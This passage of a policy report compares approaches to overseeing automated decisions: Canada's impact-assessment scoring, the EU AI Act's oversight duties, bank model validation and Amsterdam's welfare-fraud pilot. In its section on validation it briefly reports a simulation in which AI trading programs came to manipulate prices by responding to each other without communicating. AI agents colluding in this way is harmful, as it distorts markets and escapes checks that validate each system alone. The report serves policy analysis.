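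The same thing happens to any system with a raw score between roughly 86 and 99 points. A system with roughly 128 to 149 points can drop from Level IV to Level III, where it needs approval from a deputy head instead of the Treasury Board. Departments cannot lower a system's level just by carrying out the safeguards that the level requires, and have to complete a new assessment.

There is a good case for rewarding mitigation. If two departments automate the same decision, the one that tests its data and keeps proper records runs less risk. A deduction also gives project teams a reason to plan safeguards early, while they are easy to build.

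In the version PSPC used, most of the mitigation points came from records and procedures, such as an audit trail, a log of changes to the model and a process for granting access. A department got two points if a person could override the system and one more if it logged the overrides, whether or not reviewers had ever caught an error. Override features can therefore help a system reach a level where nobody has to review its decisions.

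The 80% threshold also gives a single point far too much influence. In the first version of its pay assessment, PSPC had a mitigation score of 37, and the threshold was 36.8. With one point fewer, it would have lost the whole deduction. That would not have changed the impact level, but a team whose level did depend on the deduction would be under pressure to find one more "yes".

### How departments fill in the form

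Departments assess their own systems. The World Privacy Forum's 2024 report *AI Governance on the Ground*, based partly on interviews, found that IT staff often completed the early assessments, and that nearly half of the published ones came from the immigration department. IT staff know how a system works, but may know much less about what happens to a family when an application goes wrong. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now recommends using a team from several disciplines. It has also written a guide to improve the consistency and quality of answers, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The guide suggests that the Secretariat was not satisfied with earlier answers.

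Under the official instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This seems plainly wrong for a risk assessment, because not knowing the answer to a risk question lowers the score. For example, a team that has no idea how long the effects of a decision will last gets the points for brief effects. The rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm.

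The form also leaves out much of what a reader would need to challenge the answers. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It criticizes the assessment's seemingly subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, which left no room to elaborate. The assessment described training data only by general type and included little about why the system might produce bad results. This is less true of PSPC's form, which has many written explanations, but they did not prevent the weak answers described above.

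*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the immigration department's assessment of its visa triage system, which sorts applications by risk, with applicants' Reddit posts. It concludes that the assessment does not adequately capture the harm of waiting and uncertainty. People who post about their visas are probably more anxious or dissatisfied than most applicants, so the posts can't show how common the harm is. But they do identify a harm that a form about decisions can easily miss, because a triage system that never refuses anyone can still leave some people waiting far longer than others.

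Scores from different years are not comparable either. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, one employment insurance tool scored 30 raw points and was rated Level I, while a similar tool scored 27 and was rated Level II. The two departments probably used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores.

Peer review is the main outside check. From Level II upward, experts examine the system before it goes live, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) expects them to examine the assessment too. Reviewers can come from a university, an advocacy group or another part of government. The data science team at Canada's foreign ministry, for example, reviewed a model that IRCC, the immigration department, built to speed up some work permits. Such a team has the skills to find technical mistakes but may have less reason than an outsider to argue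 that a colleague's project belongs at a higher level. Level I systems need no peer review, so systems that departments have scored too low are the least likely to get one.

The public can't easily make up for this. Canada published a register of 409 federal AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that its entries describe the technology but obscure the human discretion and training needed to operate it. A better and simple check on the scores would be to have a second team score a sample of systems without seeing the first team's answers. The Secretariat could then publish how often the two teams arrived at different levels.

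### The EU's list and its exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most uses alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs a safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes credit scoring of individuals but not detecting financial fraud.

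A list is harder to manipulate than a score. A bank can't earn its way out of the credit-scoring entry by keeping better logs. But a list is also cruder, since it covers a modest tool in a listed area and misses a dangerous one that nobody thought to include. Legislators dealt with the modest tools through an exemption in Article 6. A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and it meets at least one of four conditions:

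- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school might use such a tool to check whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern.
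- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. This limit matters for hiring. The US exemption for summaries depends on an official reading the applications, but in the EU, a tool that picks out each applicant's strengths for the job would probably count as profiling and so stay high-risk, however carefully a recruiter read the originals. A tool that only converts résumés into a standard format could well qualify as a narrow procedural task.

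The term "preparatory" can still cover work that influences a decision, such as a summary that a caseworker reads before opening the full file. Providers, the companies that develop or sell a system, decide whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before they sell the system and give it to regulators on request, and regulators can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. This is stricter than the American arrangement, in which agencies label their own tools.

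### What the Act expects of human overseers

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between a system's provider and its deployer, which is the organization that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

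Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Unlike Canada's rules for Levels III and IV, the Act does not require a person to make every high-risk decision. Having a person monitor the system and intervene when necessary may be enough if the risk is low enough. The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

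Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or a minimum time per case. A deployer could train its staff about automation bias and give them an override button, but leave them thirty seconds for each application. The deployer would struggle to argue that it had given staff the necessary support, but a regulator would need evidence about the workload to prove that it hadn't.

Regulators can't enforce these duties yet. The duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For at least another year, the best evidence on whether such oversight works will have to come from experiments and older rules elsewhere.

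### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules of this kind can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. He found that all of them assumed people are able to provide this oversight, and that policymakers had not examined the assumption.

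He argues first that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides often fail to improve decisions or introduce biases of their own. Training and explanations of the output have not reliably solved this. He then argues that when governments require oversight anyway, the promise of a human check makes a flawed or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

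Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. Canada's assessment requires part of this justification, since departments must explain why they want to automate and publish their answers. But PSPC could describe its agents' control over each case without testing how well they exercised it, and it didn't need approval from anyone outside the government.

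Green's critics mostly accept his evidence but dispute what follows from it. One reply is that oversight fails when organizations design it badly. In a checklist on human intervention, the EU's data protection supervisor states that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design and implementation (EDPS, 2026). It calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux agrees that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. He therefore proposes building institutions on distrust of them, with outside scrutiny of the overseers and requirements to justify decisions.

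This reply is persuasive up to a point, but it supports much of Green's argument. If whether oversight works depends entirely on its design, a regulator has no reason to give an organization credit for oversight until the organization shows that its own design works.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone who has been refused a benefit may want a person to hear their explanation, show some understanding and answer for the result. An overseer who catches few errors could still do that. This is a good reason to keep people in the process but not to approve a less reliable system, and policies that treat a reason for one as a reason for the other are open to Green's criticism.

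The most practical objection is to the burden of proof. Officials who decide without algorithms also make mistakes and show bias, yet nobody demands an experiment before letting them continue. If proof is slow and expensive, a useful tool may arrive years late while a backlog grows. It would make sense to require more evidence for riskier tools. A test with planted errors would cost PSPC's pay office very little, while a tool that affects child custody should have to meet a far higher standard.

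### A test with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment on one part of Green's claim. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The researchers then held interviews and workshops to learn the reasons for participants' decisions. The Commission wanted to know whether it needed strict rules against ill-intentioned use or softer support for well-meaning users.

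EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, reports that the professionals overseeing the AI were just as likely to follow its advice whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. If oversight worked as a safeguard, they should have rejected discriminatory advice more often than fair advice. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. Changing the AI therefore did more for fairness than having a professional check it, as Green would have predicted.

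Deference to the machine does not fully explain the result. EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier described the overseers in the same experiment as having "largely ignored AI advice". The two descriptions are compatible, because people can ignore most advice and still ignore good and bad advice equally often.

An invented example shows why that is a problem. Suppose a discriminatory system makes 40 unfair recommendations in every 100 and a fair one makes 5, and overseers reject 70% of the advice from each, regardless of its quality. They would accept 12 unfair recommendations from the first system and one or two from the second. The 70% override rate would look like vigorous independent judgment to a manager or regulator. But the overseers would also be rejecting 70% of the fair system's good advice and replacing it with decisions that reflect their own biases.

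The experiment is strong evidence about discrimination in hiring and lending, and weaker evidence about other errors. Discrimination is unusually hard to see in a single case, because each rejected applicant may have a plausible weakness and the pattern appears only across many decisions. A compensation agent might be much better at spotting mistakes when checking a salary against a pay table, because the table provides a clear standard. In hiring and lending, an organization would learn more by comparing outcomes across groups of applicants than by having someone review applications one at a time.

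The results also show a limit of Article 14's warning about automation bias. These professionals were already ignoring much of the system's advice, and training recruiters to distrust it may lead them to override it even more often. They needed a way to tell which advice was unfair, and a check on their own preferences when they rejected advice.

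## Banks and the independent validation of models

Banks have an older way of checking automated advice. Staff who did not build a model test it before the bank uses it, set limits on its use, and later compare its predictions with what happened, so the check doesn't depend on someone spotting a bad recommendation in a single case. This practice is called model risk management. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described it in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. Regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026 but kept much of the method.

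### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates, such as a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default. The inputs could include expert opinion, but the output had to be a number. A chatbot's written answer to a customer would not fit this definition, although a footnote called for rigorous control of more qualitative methods too.

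The regulators were concerned about misuse as well as error. A model that is accurate for the product it was designed for can be dangerous when a bank applies it to another, so validators examine a model together with its intended use. Banks were to keep an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired, listing each one's purpose, restrictions and validation dates.

How thoroughly a bank tested a model depended on the model's materiality, meaning how much it influenced business decisions and how badly its failure would hurt the bank. The regulators set no scores or fixed tiers, so each bank had to define its own levels of materiality. Materiality mostly concerns harm to the bank. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred small loans could ruin some applicants' plans without visibly affecting the bank's finances.

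The central principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that this takes incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally have no stake in whether a model passes, because a validator whose bonus depends on new lending has a reason to approve a lending model. They also need influence, because their criticism will not change anything if the head of lending can ignore it.

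The regulators also said that a bank should not leave validation to the people who use the model, because they are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them and may think a model is safe simply because its results look good for the bank. This problem differs from automation bias, which is a failure of attention, because these users may be paying close attention and still not want to object.

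### One credit model, from proposal to revalidation

In a hypothetical example, a bank with $60 billion in assets wants to automate decisions on personal loans. Its lending department proposes a model that estimates an applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, for use only on loans of up to $20,000 to existing customers. The bank lists the model in its inventory as highly material because it will be used to decide most personal loans. The head of lending becomes the model's owner and is accountable for its use.

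The developers build the model from past loans and document it in enough detail for someone new to it to understand. The validators then examine the design and the data. They change an applicant's income slightly to see whether the estimate jumps, which would suggest the model is unstable, and they compare its estimates with a credit bureau's scores. They also back-test the model by comparing its forecasts with actual results from a period the developers did not use.

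The validators find that very few of the past borrowers were self-employed. They could reject the model, but they approve it on the condition that loan officers decide applications from self-employed people until the bank has more data.

After the launch, the bank watches for early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments, because the full results take a year. It also records when and why loan officers override the model, and how those loans turn out. Under the 2011 guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the results, often meant that the model needed revision. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the override rate alone could not distinguish good judgment from indiscriminate rejection. A bank can tell the two apart if it knows how the overridden cases turned out.

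At each annual review, the validators compare expected and actual defaults. The normal range in the table is where the actual number would fall 95% of the time if the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently.

| Estimated chance of default | Loans per year | Expected defaults | Normal range | Actual, year 1 | Actual, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 28–52 | 43 | 46 |
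| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 72–108 | 86 | 118 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 63–97 | 84 | 131 |

The first year's results all fall within the range, and the validators confirm their approval. In the second year, 295 borrowers default instead of 210. The validators find that the lending department has started accepting applicants who come from a price-comparison website and are not existing customers. The model still ranks borrowers in the right order but underestimates the risk. The validators restrict it to existing customers and require a new version. The bank tests the new version alongside the old one against actual defaults before switching.

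The same comparison would reveal drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as customers or the economy change. A loan officer would have had trouble noticing either problem from individual applications, because an 8% risk and a 13% risk look much the same in one file. But the bank learned of the problem only after making a year of bad loans. It also never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so a model that overestimates the risk of lending to some group could pass every test in the table.

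### When validation becomes a formality

Outsiders can rarely tell how well banks validate their models, partly because US examiners' findings are confidential. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with their suppliers when they need the suppliers' help to answer examiners.

The best-known public failure is JPMorgan's "London Whale" affair, in which the bank lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. That January, nine months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the portfolio's risk, which roughly halved the reported figure. A JPMorgan task force reported in 2013 that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing and had not analyzed the results well enough. Staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets, one of which divided by the sum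 of two rates instead of their average. This error probably halved the model's estimate of volatility.

The trading unit had pressed for quick approval, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have overlooked flaws. The reviewers belonged to a separate group, as the guidance recommended, but they apparently lacked the influence to refuse or delay approval. The case shows that a bank can have independent validators, a written policy and a formal approval and still put a badly flawed model into use, though a single case can't show how common this is.

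### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The OCC began relaxing its approach in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The 2011 guidance had called only for an annual review, which could simply confirm the earlier validation.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance for banks of all sizes. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued the new text as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

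| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them do not count |
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
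| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are lacking, with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Overrides | Banks should track the reasons and results | No mention |
| Generative AI and agents | No mention | Excluded |

The new guidance keeps effective challenge and defines materiality more clearly, as a combination of a model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Banks need to do little more than list and monitor a model they consider immaterial. The bank in the example would probably still have compared predictions with defaults, but it could have done so less often.

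Banks also have less to fear from ignoring the guidance. The agencies state that they will not criticize banks for non-compliance, although they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. To criticize a bank for a missing validation, an examiner would therefore have to show that the omission broke a law or made the bank unsafe. In October, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing the risks from AI, wanted regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks.

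There is a reasonable argument for the change. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says the old guidance guarded against bad models, while the new guidance also recognizes the risk of not using models. A bank that spends months validating a modest improvement makes worse decisions in the meantime. This supports validating low-risk models faster, but it isn't a reason to stop studying overrides, which take little effort to record.

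### Generative AI and agents

The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", though banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for them. The agencies promised to ask the public for information on the subject, but in July they were still planning the request, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that examiners were by then already asking about AI in routine examinations.

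On November 4, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess AI systems. The framework calls them "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that covers everything the government previously called artificial intelligence. A system's risk classification may depend on the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This usefully corrects the April guidance, whose definition of a model would leave out many simple rule-based programs.

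The OCC's supervisory framework sets no requirements for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", and banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that change quickly, give varying answers or come from a vendor. Adapting the frequency makes sense, but relaxing independence is harder to justify, because a biased tester has more room to reach the result they want when a system is difficult to test.

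State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

In the UK, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied model risk principles since 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles require independent validation and define a model's output as quantitative or qualitative, so they can cover generated text. regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026) describes the British approach to AI as building on these technology-neutral principles.

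Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that firms had "little practical clarity", according to Maddock-Jones in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Both sides have a point, because a broad definition prevents the gap that the US exclusion created but does not tell a bank how to validate a chatbot.

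Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, went further in November 2025 by proposing guidelines specifically for AI, including generative AI and agents. Financial firms would keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The reliance rating resembles the American "principal basis" test for federal agencies, but it is one of three ratings and is not decisive alone.

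### How much financial firms delegate

The most recent central bank survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. About 100 firms completed it, and their answers were self-reported. It found that 86% of firms use AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Financial Times reporting, adds that 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

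In the 2024 edition of the survey, firms rated 16% of their AI uses as highly material and 62% as low in materiality, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of uses in the same survey involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Fully autonomous uses made up 2% of all uses. The 2% in the 2026 survey is a share of firms, so the two figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

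### Where validation struggles

Vendors supply 53% of the most material AI systems at UK financial firms, according to the 2026 survey (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances, according to 凤凰网. Relying on those assurances is close to the opposite of effective challenge, since a vendor has a stake in the result.

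Regulators anticipated the problem in 2011. They expected vendors to supply test results and explain their products' limitations, but still expected banks to validate their own use of each product. A bank that cannot see the code can still vary the inputs, compare the output with another model's and track the results for its own customers, so secrecy does not excuse the 81%. A small bank may lack the staff to do this, but banks that buy the same product could share the cost of an independent test, provided each one then checked the results on its own customers.

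Frequent vendor updates are a bigger obstacle. If a full validation takes three months and the vendor updates the system every two, the validators will always be approving a version that the bank no longer runs. The bank could ask the vendor to freeze a version, or it could rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update. The reruns would catch a sudden drop in quality on familiar cases but miss new kinds of error.

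Open-ended output is the hardest to validate, because the bank may never observe a result to compare it with. Suppose an AI system summarizes loan files and leaves out a customer's second mortgage. Nobody discovers the omission if the customer repays, and if the customer defaults, the bank may blame the economy or the loan officer. Validators would have to check a sample of summaries against the original files, or plant important facts in test files and count how many the system reports. Either method can give a usable error rate for one well-defined task, such as listing debts, but validators would learn little from it about an assistant that employees can ask anything.

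Validating systems separately can also miss what happens when they interact. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton study that simulated AI programs trading with each other. The programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to consider the combined risk of their models, but a bank can do that only for its own. Each trading program could pass its own bank's validation, and only a regulator or an exchange could test the programs together.

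## Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful about using algorithms to look for welfare fraud. In 2019, the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents receiving childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations drove families into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) blames the scandal partly on a discriminatory algorithm that the tax authority used to search for fraud.

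Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city tested it thoroughly, used it on real applicants in 2023, and then abandoned it. The journalism nonprofit Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data, so outsiders know far more about this pilot than about most.

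### The model and its inputs

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators may demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and payments may arrive late in the meantime. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

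The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see how much each input raised or lowered an applicant's score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for ethnicity, such as postal codes. The model flagged any applicant who scored above 0.56.

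The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which didn't represent ordinary applications well. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records would reproduce past biases. An explainable model doesn't prevent this, because a caseworker could see that several addresses had raised someone's score, but not whether earlier investigators had been too hard on people who moved often.

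### Four ways to measure fairness

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so the test was close to a silent trial. The city wanted to know whether the model's mistakes fell evenly on different groups. There are several ways to measure this, and Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the original model.

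| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share has nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

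The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, where it looks biased against Dutch applicants. This can happen because the figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch. When groups differ in this way, narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. For example, if the city cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 per 1,000 to the Dutch level of 137, and lost 34 of the 354 correct flags as a result, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would fall from 33% to 30%, further below the Dutch rate of 39.6%.

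Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That seems sensible given what an investigation involves. But the measure, like every other in the table except statistical parity, depends on staff to decide which flags were wrong. If investigators find fault more readily with a migrant's file, some wrongful flags on migrants will count as correct.

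### Reweighting the training data

The first model did badly on the city's chosen measure. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured bias in its own caseworkers' decisions, which organizations rarely do before they introduce such a system. They had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed the old process was neutral.

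The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the records contain 100 non-Western people, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 Western people, 40 of them worth investigating. The developers could count each of the 60 non-Western cases worth investigating as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, so that both sets add up to 50. For the Western people, they would count each of the 40 cases worth investigating as one and a quarter and each of the other 60 as five-sixths. The weighted data would then contain no link between nationality and being worth investigating, so the model would be less likely to rely on inputs that happen to indicate nationality.

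The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The model was as likely as before to wrongly flag men, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

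Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting could also hide bias against smaller groups. A model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. The city would have fewer cases for detecting such bias in smaller groups.

### Experts approve, welfare recipients object

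The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, analyzing so much personal data to find them was "disproportionate".

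The advisory council's criticism led the developers to use fewer inputs and drop age. These changes couldn't satisfy people who objected to the whole idea, and the council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted it would ever have agreed, because members were too afraid of another scandal. The council could only advise, so the city went ahead. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

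### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. The city gave staff instructions and training to prevent automation bias.

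Accounts differ on whether caseworkers independently screened the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The register's description fits this second account better. If Lighthouse is right, the city had to compare the model with the caseworkers' earlier record, and any change in who was applying could have distorted the result.

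The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified. The bias had also changed direction.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost no difference | Men |
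| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model probably produced the extra flags because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. It had learned from records in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The gap may be partly due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 160 of the 1,600 applicants, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A model that treated both sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than one time in five.

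The city's own account of the pilot is more favorable. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an article on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The conclusion about bias seems fair for a pilot of this size. The claim about false positives may refer to the proportion of flags that were wrong. For example, if caseworkers flagged 70 people in 1,000 and were wrong about 40, while the model flagged 100 and was wrong about 55, the proportion would fall from 57% to 55%, but 15 more people would face a needless check. The number of people wrongly flagged matters more than the proportion for a city trying to reduce needless investigations.

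### Why the city could refuse

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), ended the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Before the pilot, the city had decided to judge the model on bias and on whether it selected applications better than caseworkers did, so it could not easily declare success afterwards on other grounds, such as faster processing. Because the city had already measured its caseworkers' performance, it could also see that the model's 20% advantage in internal testing had largely disappeared in live use. Without that baseline, an official could have presented every justified flag as a success for the model.

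Officials were also able to stop the pilot more easily because city staff had developed Smart Check themselves. No vendor had a long contract to defend, and caseworkers could resume the screening. De Koning said the city's attitude was to "see if it was going to work". Officials also had a political reason to stop. Groot Wassink said that after the childcare scandal he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". A city with less fear of scandal, or one that had already dismissed its caseworkers, might have continued despite the same results.

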